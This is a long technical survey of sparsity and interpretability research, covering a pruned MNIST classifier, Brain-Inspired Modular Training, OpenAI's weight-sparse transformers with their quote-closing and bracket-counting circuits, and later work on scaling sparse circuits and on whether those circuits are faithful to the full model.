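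A network can also become easier to interpret while becoming less sparse. *Self-Ablating Transformers* restricted small language models to their most strongly activated neurons and attention units at any moment. Their circuits became more localised and their neurons more specialised, but overall sparsity fell. The constraint applied to activations rather than weights, so this is only indirect evidence about pruning.

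A network with few inputs per neuron may need many more neurons. One ordinary neuron can take all 784 pixels as input. Three-input neurons would need a tree of at least 392 neurons in seven layers to do the same, with 1,175 connections instead of 784. Each connection is simpler to understand, but there are 391 extra neurons to name. Gao and colleagues likewise describe their sparse language models as having many more neurons and far fewer connections per neuron.

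Even a very small network can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights and biases) that researchers at the Alignment Research Center trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest that they studied seriously has 432, and they did not fully understand it. Hilton's standard for full understanding is demanding, and these networks have different designs from the digit classifier. Still, the pruned digit classifier in the 2020 experiment had 539 weights, so its small size alone did not guarantee that anyone could read it.

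### Dropout and superposition in a toy model

Ordinary dropout might reduce superposition even without making weights sparse. A small study tested this with the toy network that Elhage and colleagues had used, which compresses a list of features $x$ into a few hidden values and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = \text{dropout}(Wx), \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

When features were rare, the original network stored all five in two hidden values. With dropout, the network at most paired features in opposite directions, and the features lined up with individual neurons. Dropout also reduced superposition of rare features in a larger version with 20 features and five hidden values.

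The study suggests this happens because dropout disturbs a feature more often when it is spread over more neurons. If a feature is spread over $n$ neurons and each drops out with chance $p$, all of them are present with probability $(1-p)^n$. At the main drop rate of 0.4, a feature stored on one neuron is undisturbed 60% of the time, and a feature spread over five neurons only 8%.

However, a drop rate of 0.4 also made the network worse at its task, and longer training did not close the gap. A rate of 0.15 had a smaller effect on both performance and superposition. The loss in performance doesn't by itself explain the reduction in superposition, because a network trained without dropout to the same level of performance still had much more superposition. But when features differed in importance and occurred often, dropout slightly increased superposition, perhaps because the network needed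 some redundancy.

That exception fits a more general worry that dropout encourages a network to keep spare copies of its computations. Mianjy and colleagues' analysis also suggested this, because it showed that ordinary dropout favours many units with limited influence. Spare copies can be hard to interpret even if each one is simple. Targeted dropout should cause less duplication because it doesn't drop the largest weights, but the toy study didn't test this, as it used only ordinary unit dropout.

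### Neurons in dense models may already be readable

If superposition is rarer than researchers believed, there is less need to prevent it with sparse weights. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference.

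Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things may have developed through small, sensible steps, a process Cammarata calls "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata also trained versions of an improved image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories but did not combine unrelated concepts. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. This is some evidence against the worry that limited capacity forces neurons to represent unrelated things, although Cammarata varied the network's size rather than deleting individual weights.

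Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons by using them to predict how strongly a neuron would activate on each token. They then replaced the neuron's strong activations with the predictions, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

Shone and Dunlap studied how models store facts and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra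 training.

testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the findings of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues depend on the texts they tested. The post proposes repeating the tests on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. An explanation that works on familiar text is less useful if it fails on the unusual inputs that most worry people.

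inneratom-ai questions how few neurons a model really needs. Tigges and colleagues left a block of neurons that is active for every token out of their count. With that block included, the share of active neurons that the model keeps under their rule rises from about 8% to about 18%.

Even if the neuron findings are correct, the path-counting argument still mostly holds, because someone has to trace a fact through all the readable neurons that store it.

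### Pruning the digit classifier to 539 weights

The researchers who pruned the digit network in 2020 chose to draw its whole computation, because sparsity should clearly help with that kind of inspection. The dense network scored over 95% on MNIST after three passes through the training images. They pruned it with the lottery ticket procedure, deleting weights but keeping all 74 biases, until 539 of its 26,432 weights remained, an average of about seven inputs per neuron. Accuracy fell to 90.5%, which roughly doubled the number of errors.

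They drew the result as a flow graph, in which each vertex is an input or an arithmetic operation and each edge carries a value from one to the next. It had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges. Although 98% of the weights were gone, the graph was still too crowded to show how the network worked.

Two changes made the graph easier to read. Most of it belonged to the first layer, where each neuron computes a weighted sum of pixels, so they replaced each sum with a 28-by-28 picture showing positive weights in green, negative weights in red and zeros in grey. They also drew a separate graph for each digit, showing only the parts that affected its score, but this hid which parts several digits shared.

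Some of the pictures showed recognisable shapes, but others looked like random pixels, as one might expect if a neuron keeps only a few of its 784 weights. The layers above were still dense and hard to understand.

The network was easier to follow on one image at a time. The researchers drew each edge so that its thickness showed the size of the value it carried and its colour showed the sign. For an image of a 1, the graph showed that the network rejected 0 mainly because one neuron had detected ink in the middle. An image of a 6 activated some of the neurons that support 0, but the neuron for central ink outweighed them. These examples explain individual decisions, but they don't give a general account of how the network recognises a 0.

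### Leaving the first layer dense

Pruning the first layer had gained the researchers little, because a picture can show 784 weights as easily as seven. They tried again, leaving that layer intact and pruning only the two layers above it. The new network scored 93.5% and kept about 95% of its original weights, nearly all of them in the first layer. The upper layers kept at most about 150 of their 1,344 weights, or fewer than four per neuron on average, and were several times smaller than in the first attempt.

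| Network | Weights | Accuracy | How readable it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26,432 | Over 95% | Not drawn |
| All layers pruned | 539 | 90.5% | Some clear pictures, upper layers still tangled |
| Only upper layers pruned | About 25,100 | 93.5% | Less clear pictures, upper layers easy to follow |

The graph for each digit now fitted in a single diagram. The pictures were harder to interpret than before, but readers could easily see what the network did with each neuron's output. The researchers concluded that the number of weights is probably a poor measure of a network's readability. Sparsity helped when every weight needed its own arrow, but it was unnecessary when a picture could show the weights together.

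This network has no detector for 2s, which would be easy to miss in a dense network. Its score for the digit 2 is −2.39 for every image, so it classifies an image as a 2 only when the scores for all the other digits fall below that value.

This is less strange than it sounds. The formula that turns scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

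Subtracting the same number from all ten scores doesn't change the network's prediction. The network can therefore keep one score fixed and compute the other nine relative to it, so it needs no weights for the fixed one.

### A balancing agent and a convolutional network

The researchers also pruned a network that plays CartPole, a simple control task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards, and pruned it while it still achieved the maximum score. The drawing showed that the agent did not use the cart's velocity, one of its inputs.

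If no path in the pruned network leads from an input to any output, that input can't affect the agent's decisions in any situation, including untested ones. Other methods often can't provide this certainty. In a dense network, a researcher could vary the velocity many times, see no effect, and still not be able to rule one out.

The attempt to make convolutional networks readable failed. The researchers pruned one with three convolutional layers and a final dense layer from 29,742 weights to 187, and its accuracy fell to 80%. The graph for the digit 7 alone still had 1,659 vertices. Because the network reuses each filter across the whole image, a single weight in its first layer stands for 676 multiplications. The researchers would have needed a different kind of picture, as they did for the first layer of the digit network.

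### What readers made of it

One reviewer liked the method because it shows exactly what a network computes, without inventing a plausible story or leaving out details. The pictures for the digit 7, for example, suggested that the network relies heavily on the top few rows of the image being blank. But the reviewer doubted that the method would work on larger models, because a drawing that leaves nothing out soon becomes very complicated. With 539 weights, the digit classifier was already almost too complicated to draw this way.

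In the most detailed interpretation, another reader said the network seemed to recognise most digits by ruling out the others. Two of the first-layer pictures worked as detectors for "not a 0", two roughly for "not a 9" and three for "not a 4". The detectors that ruled out 1 reacted strongly to ink near the bottom edge, which seemed odd because a 1 is a tall digit.

The reader traced this to the way MNIST prepares its images, which shifts each digit so that its centre of mass is at the centre of the picture. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so the shift moves it down and its foot ends up closer to the bottom edge. A 1 is balanced and hardly moves, so ink near the bottom is evidence against a 1. A 3 has most of its ink on the right and moves left, so ink at the far right is evidence against a 3 and may belong to the tail of a 2.

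If this explanation is correct, the network relies on an accident of the data and doesn't use much of what people look for, such as whether a line is straight or whether two strokes meet. The explanation could be tested by checking whether a network trained on images centred by their outer edges, instead of by their centre of mass, needs a different strategy, as it should. The explanation was probably the most useful result of the experiment. Finding it took pictures of pixels and a reader who knew how the images had been prepared. The reader thought the approach would be harder to use on data that people can't see as shapes.

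A third reader asked why anyone would use a neural network for this. If the goal is a small structure in which a person can follow every step, one could train a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of simple tests. In the clearer version of the digit network, the first layer turns the image into 32 numbers, and a small, tree-like calculation uses them to classify the digit. The reader saw gradient descent here as an elaborate way to produce those numbers.

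This objection is strongest where each input already has a meaning, as in medical or credit records. It is weaker for images, because a standard decision tree tests one pixel at a time, while a neuron can combine hundreds. But the objection shows how little of the digit network the drawing explained. The part people could follow had about 150 weights, and the other 25,000 were in pictures that were often unclear.

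### The missing experiment with targeted dropout

No one, including Gomez and colleagues, appears to have published an experiment that trains a network with targeted dropout to read it. The 2020 experiment is the closest substitute, since it also deleted the smallest weights, but it did not train the network with targeted dropout first.

The two methods could produce quite different networks from the same budget of about 539 weights. The version of targeted dropout that fixes the number of inputs per neuron could give each of the 74 neurons exactly seven inputs. That would prevent the neurons with many inputs that made the upper layers of the pruned classifier hard to follow. But each first-layer neuron would then have only seven pixels, which might look as random as many of the 2020 pictures did. The clearest drawing came from a dense first layer, so applying targeted dropout only to the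 layers above would be the more promising test.

### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Another way to get a readable drawing is to make the drawing part of the training objective. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, call their version Brain-Inspired Modular Training. They place each neuron at a point in space and make long connections more expensive than short ones, much as a long nerve fibre costs a brain energy and room. The loss becomes

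$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum d\,|w|$$

where $d$ is the length of the connection with weight $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (There is a similar penalty on the biases.) If all the lengths were equal, this would be ordinary $L^1$ regularisation. The extra factor pushes training towards groups of neighbouring neurons that work together, which a person can see as separate modules.

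Gradient descent can get stuck with two useful neurons on opposite sides of a layer. Every few hundred steps, the training program therefore swaps each of the neurons with the largest total weights with another neuron in its layer if that shortens the connections. Each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, so the swap changes the network's layout but not what it computes.

The drawings were very clear on small mathematical tasks. One network learned two formulas, one of which used only inputs 2 and 4 and the other only inputs 1 and 3, and it split into two separate halves. Liu and colleagues could also read off how it computed its results. It approximated the square of a number as

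$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

which gives 0.98 for $x = 1$ and 0.83 for $x = -1$. On a task of separating two crescent-shaped groups of points, they wrote the entire classifier as a formula, and removing any one of its weights caused errors.

A clear drawing can still suggest a wrong explanation. One network learned to combine the 24 ways of rearranging four objects, using only nine active input neurons for each arrangement. A known mathematical description also uses nine numbers for each arrangement, in a 3-by-3 matrix, which suggested that the network had learned these matrices. But Liu and colleagues tried 100 times to convert the neurons' values into such matrices with a linear transformation, and every attempt left more than half of the variation unexplained. The network had therefore not simply learned the matrices.

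Another network learned addition on a clock face with 59 hours and formed three modules, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters. A vote among three reliable voters should survive the loss of one, but removing any one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The modules seem to depend on each other more than the comparison implies. Changing the starting weights by about a millionth led to a noticeably different network, though with a similar tree-like shape, so a reader who learns how one network solves a task may find that another run solves it differently.

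On MNIST, the method reduced accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.0%. Most weights in the network's middle layer were negative, and most in its last layer were positive. Liu and colleagues interpret this as "pattern mismatching", meaning that the network detects evidence that an image is not a particular digit. This agrees with what the reader of the 2020 network had noticed, although the two networks were trained differently.

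The accuracy is not directly comparable with the pruned classifier's 90.5%, because Liu and colleagues did not have to delete any weights. Their drawings include every weight, though most are too thin to see. They did test deletion on one small regression task, where magnitude pruning did less damage after training with the length penalty than after $L^1$ regularisation alone. Like targeted dropout, their method prepares a network for pruning.

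*Growing Bonsai Networks with RNNs* describes a hobby project with a similar aim. It trains tiny recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, and prunes them into small graphs. Its author designed an activation function that lets a single neuron act as almost any basic logic gate, added a custom penalty on weights, and often restarted training until a run began well. One reader felt that the activation function was close to cheating, because the network should discover useful structures before people try to understand them. The same complaint applies, more mildly, to the length penalty. The more a training method pushes a network to look simple, the less a drawing of that network shows about how ordinarily trained networks solve the same task.

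## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

In the 2020 experiment, researchers trained a dense digit classifier, pruned it and then tried to draw all of it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models with most weights held at zero, and drew only the circuit behind one behaviour at a time. They published the work in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their clearest circuit has nine connections and fits in a single diagram, but the models that contain such circuits are small and take a lot of compute to train.

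### Training with a limit on nonzero weights

The models resemble GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Like other transformers, they keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each position in the list is a channel, and a typical model in the paper has 2,048 channels. Every layer has two blocks that read from the channels and add their results back to them. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block contains neurons that process each token separately. In a dense model, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel.

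Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code that earlier OpenAI models had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They used AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that bases each update on running averages of past gradients. The loop is short:

```
for each training step:
    compute the loss and the gradients of all weights
    update all weights with AdamW
    lower the limit k, if the schedule says so
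    for each weight matrix:
        keep the k largest weights by absolute value
        set the rest to 0
```

Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights nonzero. The number of nonzero weights allowed starts at the full count and falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Even at one in 100, a neuron that could take input from 2,048 channels has only about 20 inputs on average.

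The program leaves every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights so that the ranking doesn't disconnect any neuron completely. Many neurons still died, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would keep this rule. It made the loss worse, its effect on interpretability was unclear, and it may preserve neurons the model doesn't need.

The learning rate also has to rise as the number of nonzero weights falls. Gao and colleagues multiply it by $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a hundredfold cut in nonzero weights makes the learning rate ten times larger. Without this change, gradually lowering the limit on nonzero weights brought no benefit.

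The model keeps one dense part, a table that gives a score to every pair of neighbouring tokens. The model adds the scores for the latest token to its final outputs, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. That is a lot beside the 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights in the models Gao and colleagues compare, but each entry is easy to interpret because it concerns a single pair of tokens.

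Gao and colleagues also tried the $L^0$ penalty of Louizos and colleagues, which they modified to improve it. On a small language task, the penalty gave a slightly higher loss than ranking weights by size at every level of sparsity. Gale and colleagues had found something similar for translation at high sparsity.

### Comparison with ramping targeted dropout

This loop is much like ramping targeted dropout. Both methods rank weights by size and gradually tighten the limit, so the network finishes training in nearly its final form. However, Gao and colleagues do not derive their method from targeted dropout or cite it. They credit Zhu and Gupta for the gradual schedule and describe their method as similar to RigL, which relocates connections during training.

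| | Weight-sparse training | Ramping targeted dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights compete | All those in a matrix | Those entering the same neuron |
| What happens to the smallest | Reset to zero at every step | Masked at random, with their values kept |
| Do they receive gradients while off? | Yes | No |
| How the limit tightens | Number of weights falls over the first half of training | γ and α rise over about the first 98 epochs |
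| After training | Already sparse | One last cut |

Weight-sparse training and targeted dropout differ mainly in how a small weight can recover. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and a useful weight would gain 0.01 with each update. In weight-sparse training, the program resets the weight to zero after every update, so it never gets past 0.01. A weight stays only if a single update takes it past the cut-off, which can happen because the program also computes gradients for zeroed weights and keeps their running averages. In targeted dropout with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the weight keeps what it gains and passes the cut-off after about 12 steps, including six in which it is switched off.

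Late in training, the advantage shifts to weight-sparse training, which can replace connections until the last step. With targeted dropout, the connections are almost fixed once $\alpha$ reaches 100%.

Which weights a pruning method ranks against each other also affects how the network looks when drawn. Targeted dropout gives every neuron in a layer the same number of inputs, while Gao and colleagues set only a minimum, so some of their neurons can have many more inputs than others.

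### Finding the circuit for one task

A model of this size is too large to read in full, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens in Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A third tests whether it can track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

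For each task, the researchers look for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that can still do it. A circuit is made of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention block, or one point where a block reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

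Trying every combination of nodes is impossible, so a training program learns which to keep. Each node $i$ gets a number $\tau_i$, which sets a switch $m_i$ to 1 if $\tau_i$ is positive and to 0 otherwise. The node's activation $x_i$ then becomes

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over ordinary training text. A node that is switched off still outputs a number, but the number no longer depends on the prompt. This is mean ablation. The program adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise

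$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\sum_i m_i$$

so each node it keeps costs $c$ and has to reduce the task loss by more than that to be worth including. The weights of the model do not change. Like the count in an $L^0$ penalty, a switch has no useful gradient, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.

Afterwards, the program adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. It also rescales the model's final outputs, because circuits are often over- or underconfident. The same set of switches has to work for every prompt in the task and at every token. The results depend heavily on the search settings, so Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task.

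They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss, averaged over the tasks. Freezing only the circuits' nodes, with the rest of the model intact, severely damaged performance, which showed that the circuits were necessary.

Part of the sixteenfold gap comes from counting edges. For example, the same ten neurons reading from the same 100 channels have 1,000 edges in a dense model and about ten at 99% sparsity. The edge count is a fair measure of how many connections a person has to follow, but it doesn't show that a sparse model uses fewer nodes for a task.

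In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) measured circuit size by counting nodes in models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage seems real but uneven, and Drori doubts that the extracted circuits always reflect what the full model does.

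### The string-closing circuit

To close a string with the right quotation mark, single or double, a model has to find the opening mark, which may be many tokens back, and copy its type. Attention can do both. An attention head compares a query $q$ from the current token with a key $k_t$ from each earlier token $t$, and uses the results to average the values $v_t$ that those tokens offer:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\,q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q k_s}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t a_t\,v_t$$

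If $q k_t$ is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at ten other tokens, the opening mark gets about 94% of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the output is about 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign shows which kind of mark it was.

The circuit that Gao and colleagues found works like this. The model starts with one channel for single marks and another for double marks. Two neurons in the first MLP block turn these into two more useful signals:

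- a "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of mark
- a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It finds the opening mark, copies its type to the current token and raises the score of the matching closing mark. The published diagram shows all 12 nodes and 9 edges of the circuit, with their weights.

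The query is nearly constant, so the head attends to an opening mark whatever the current token is. Gao and colleagues tested this simplification on ordinary code, where fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss by about a sixth as much as deleting it did.

The circuit's two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. A person could check all 41, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without starting from the task. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout ordinary code, while others also respond to other things.

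This circuit is unusually clean. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple. Each took about a day's work, including removing leftover nodes by hand. Across all 20 tasks, the average circuit in their sparse models had hundreds or thousands of edges, depending on the model.

### The bracket counter and its mistakes

The second circuit determines whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two. A flat list such as `[5, 3, 11` needs one, while the last row of a nested list, such as `[[5, 3`, needs two.

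The circuit begins with a detector for opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector over all the tokens so far. Its query is close to zero, so it gives every token equal attention. If the text contains $b$ opening brackets and $n$ tokens, and the detector outputs 1 for each bracket, the average is

$$d = \frac{b}{n}$$

The model uses this to measure nesting depth. A second head favours the double bracket if the measure exceeds a threshold.

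An average is a poor way to count brackets, because it also depends on the length of the text and includes brackets unrelated to the list. The table shows what such a circuit would do with a threshold of 0.15. The numbers are illustrative.

| Text before the answer | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
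| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 13 | 0.15 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then found them in the full, unablated model. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. On nested lists of up to about 70 elements, the probability it assigned to the right answer fell as the list grew, closely following the shrinking depth signal, until the model chose the wrong answer.

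These tests are better evidence than a low task loss, because a circuit that counted brackets and one that averaged them would do equally well on short, tidy lists. Only unusual prompts can distinguish the two. However, the predictions do not confirm every connection in the diagram, since other averaging circuits would make the same mistakes.

Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that sparse training doesn't cause the weakness. The dense models may still use a different circuit, because long lists could be difficult for other reasons.

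The bracket circuit needed more simplifying than the string circuit. The full model has another attention layer that mostly amplifies the depth signal, and an MLP block that adjusts the final scores. Gao and colleagues removed both from the diagram and rescaled two signals to compensate. Rescaling can hide real complexity, so they checked that the removed parts were redundant. Replacing the attention layer's contribution to the depth signal with a multiple of the earlier signal, plus a constant, did about a sixth as much damage as deleting that contribution.

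The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Their third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one attention head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again later, a second head attends to that copy and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues have only a partial explanation of this circuit. They say they are "confident" about the string circuit and "reasonably confident" about the bracket counter, but say only that they believe their account of the third.

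### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. It has more places to put each connection and fewer connections per neuron. Starting with a wider network also made Frankle and Carbin's pruned digit classifiers more accurate.

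Training for longer improved the model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing each activation in a circuit with one of two values, as if every node were either on or off. The results were noisy, but this usually worked better in models with more nonzero weights. So the sparsest models have the smallest circuits, but the strength of a signal may matter more in them, and a reader has to explain that too. For example, the strength of the depth signal matters in the bracket counter.

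The largest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on these blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. The training loop also computes gradients for all the weights, including the zeros. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not close it, because routing each weight separately takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

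Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train leading models this way. In a post about the paper, they say their main aim is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Studying it could show researchers what kinds of circuit to look for in stronger models.

That aim is still distant. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still treats scaling and the amount of compute required as open problems.

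Many parts of the existing sparse models also lack a simple explanation. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models are not yet wide enough to avoid it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* measures how far single weights can be explained. The procedure deletes one weight, records the positions where the model's predictions change, and has another language model write a short rule describing them. The weight passes if the rule also accounts for the deletion's effect on ten new text samples and covers no more than half of all positions.

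| Model | Share of tested nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity made the share of weights that passed about six times as large, but more than 80% of the nonzero weights still failed in both sparse models. Some of these failures probably mean little, since many weights have effects too small to measure reliably. But even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter passed.

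### Bridges to dense models

Most people who want to understand a language model already have a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to extend their method to such models by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention and MLP block, a "bridge" translates activations between the two models in both directions. Training aims to make these translations accurate and to make runs that start in one model and finish in the other match the dense model's predictions.

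A researcher can then change one channel in the sparse model and translate that change to the dense model. Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. When they moved the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single one. In a second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's answer moved in the expected direction, but less than in the first test.

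The tests show that researchers can use a readable channel to locate something that influences the dense model. But the tests covered only two channels, which Gao and colleagues picked by hand, and don't show that the dense model computes its answer through the same circuit.

### Larger and cheaper versions

Sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense training. OpenAI described two ways to address this, which are extracting sparse circuits from dense models and finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones. Drori's code helps a little with the second, because it trains sparse models about three times as fast as the code that Gao and colleagues released. It also includes the circuit search and the bridges.

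Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used the same rule of keeping the largest weights in models with about 416 million parameters. These models have roughly 42 million nonzero weights at 90% sparsity and 104 million at 75%, compared with 14.8 million in the largest model on Gao and colleagues' chart. But they are much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models, and they learned only nine kinds of artificial proof step in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. At 75% sparsity, accuracy was high when the problems had a uniform format and lower when the format varied. The study shows that models of this size can be trained with the rule, but it does not establish that a general language model would remain readable.

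Starting from a finished dense model has saved much more. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

A new set of units lies between $A$ and $B$. Each unit reads from the inputs with nonzero weights in its column of $A$ and writes to the outputs with nonzero weights in its row of $B$. The method needs only a small sample of text, which it uses to determine where accuracy matters most. It alternates between fitting $A$ and fitting $B$, and cuts each back to a fixed number of nonzero weights during the fitting.

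Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model and compared the result with a model trained from scratch using Gao and colleagues' method. Both models had 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices.

| Method | Training text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Two sparse factors, then fine-tuning | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
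| Sparse training from scratch | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

After fine-tuning, the factored model performed as well as the model trained from scratch, using less than 1% of the text. On two tasks, both models' circuits were about the same size. On two others, ablating the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely reduced its performance, so only the factored model's circuits passed the test of necessity.

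The token counts leave out GPT-2's original training, which is reasonable if the goal is to explain an existing model. A more serious limit is that the matrices were only about 68% sparse, so the comparison does not cover the extreme sparsity at which Gao and colleagues found their cleanest circuits. Yan and colleagues also tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and again found circuits with fewer edges than a rival method's, but they replaced only one matrix and left the rest of the model as dense as before.

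In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) make attention sparse instead of the weights, limiting how often one token reads from another. They put a random gate on each link between tokens and penalise the expected number of open gates, much as Louizos and colleagues do for weights. They also constrain the loss to stay close to its original level. In OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, only 0.44% of the links stayed active, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for some tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. The method simplifies the routes between tokens at a scale that weight-sparse training hasn't approached, but the weights inside each head and MLP block remain dense.

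*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead limits how many neurons can be active. Each layer of its small story-writing model has 8,192 neurons, and at most eight can be active for any token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 of these neurons and used them to predict when the neurons would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and an eighth as many neurons. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons almost fully reproduced the story-writing model's prediction, and the typical circuit had 12.

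Such a circuit explains one prediction on one prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues require their circuits to work across a whole task. Each neuron also takes input from all 256 channels in the model, so a person can learn what the neuron responds to but would have to follow 256 weights to see how it computes that response.

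## Whether the small circuits describe what the model does

Gao and colleagues accept a circuit if it can do the task with the rest of the model frozen, and if the model fails with the circuit frozen. A circuit can pass both tests and still be unfaithful, meaning that it reaches its answers differently from the full model. In 2026, Jacob Drori applied their method to new tasks and found small, easily explained circuits that did not accurately describe how the model worked.

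### How a search can create a circuit

Suppose one part of a model adds 3 to the score of an answer and another part subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so a search for the smallest circuit will delete both. But both parts affect the score, since deleting either one alone would change it by 3. A search can also delete parts whose effects don't cancel exactly, which pushes the score in whatever direction the task requires.

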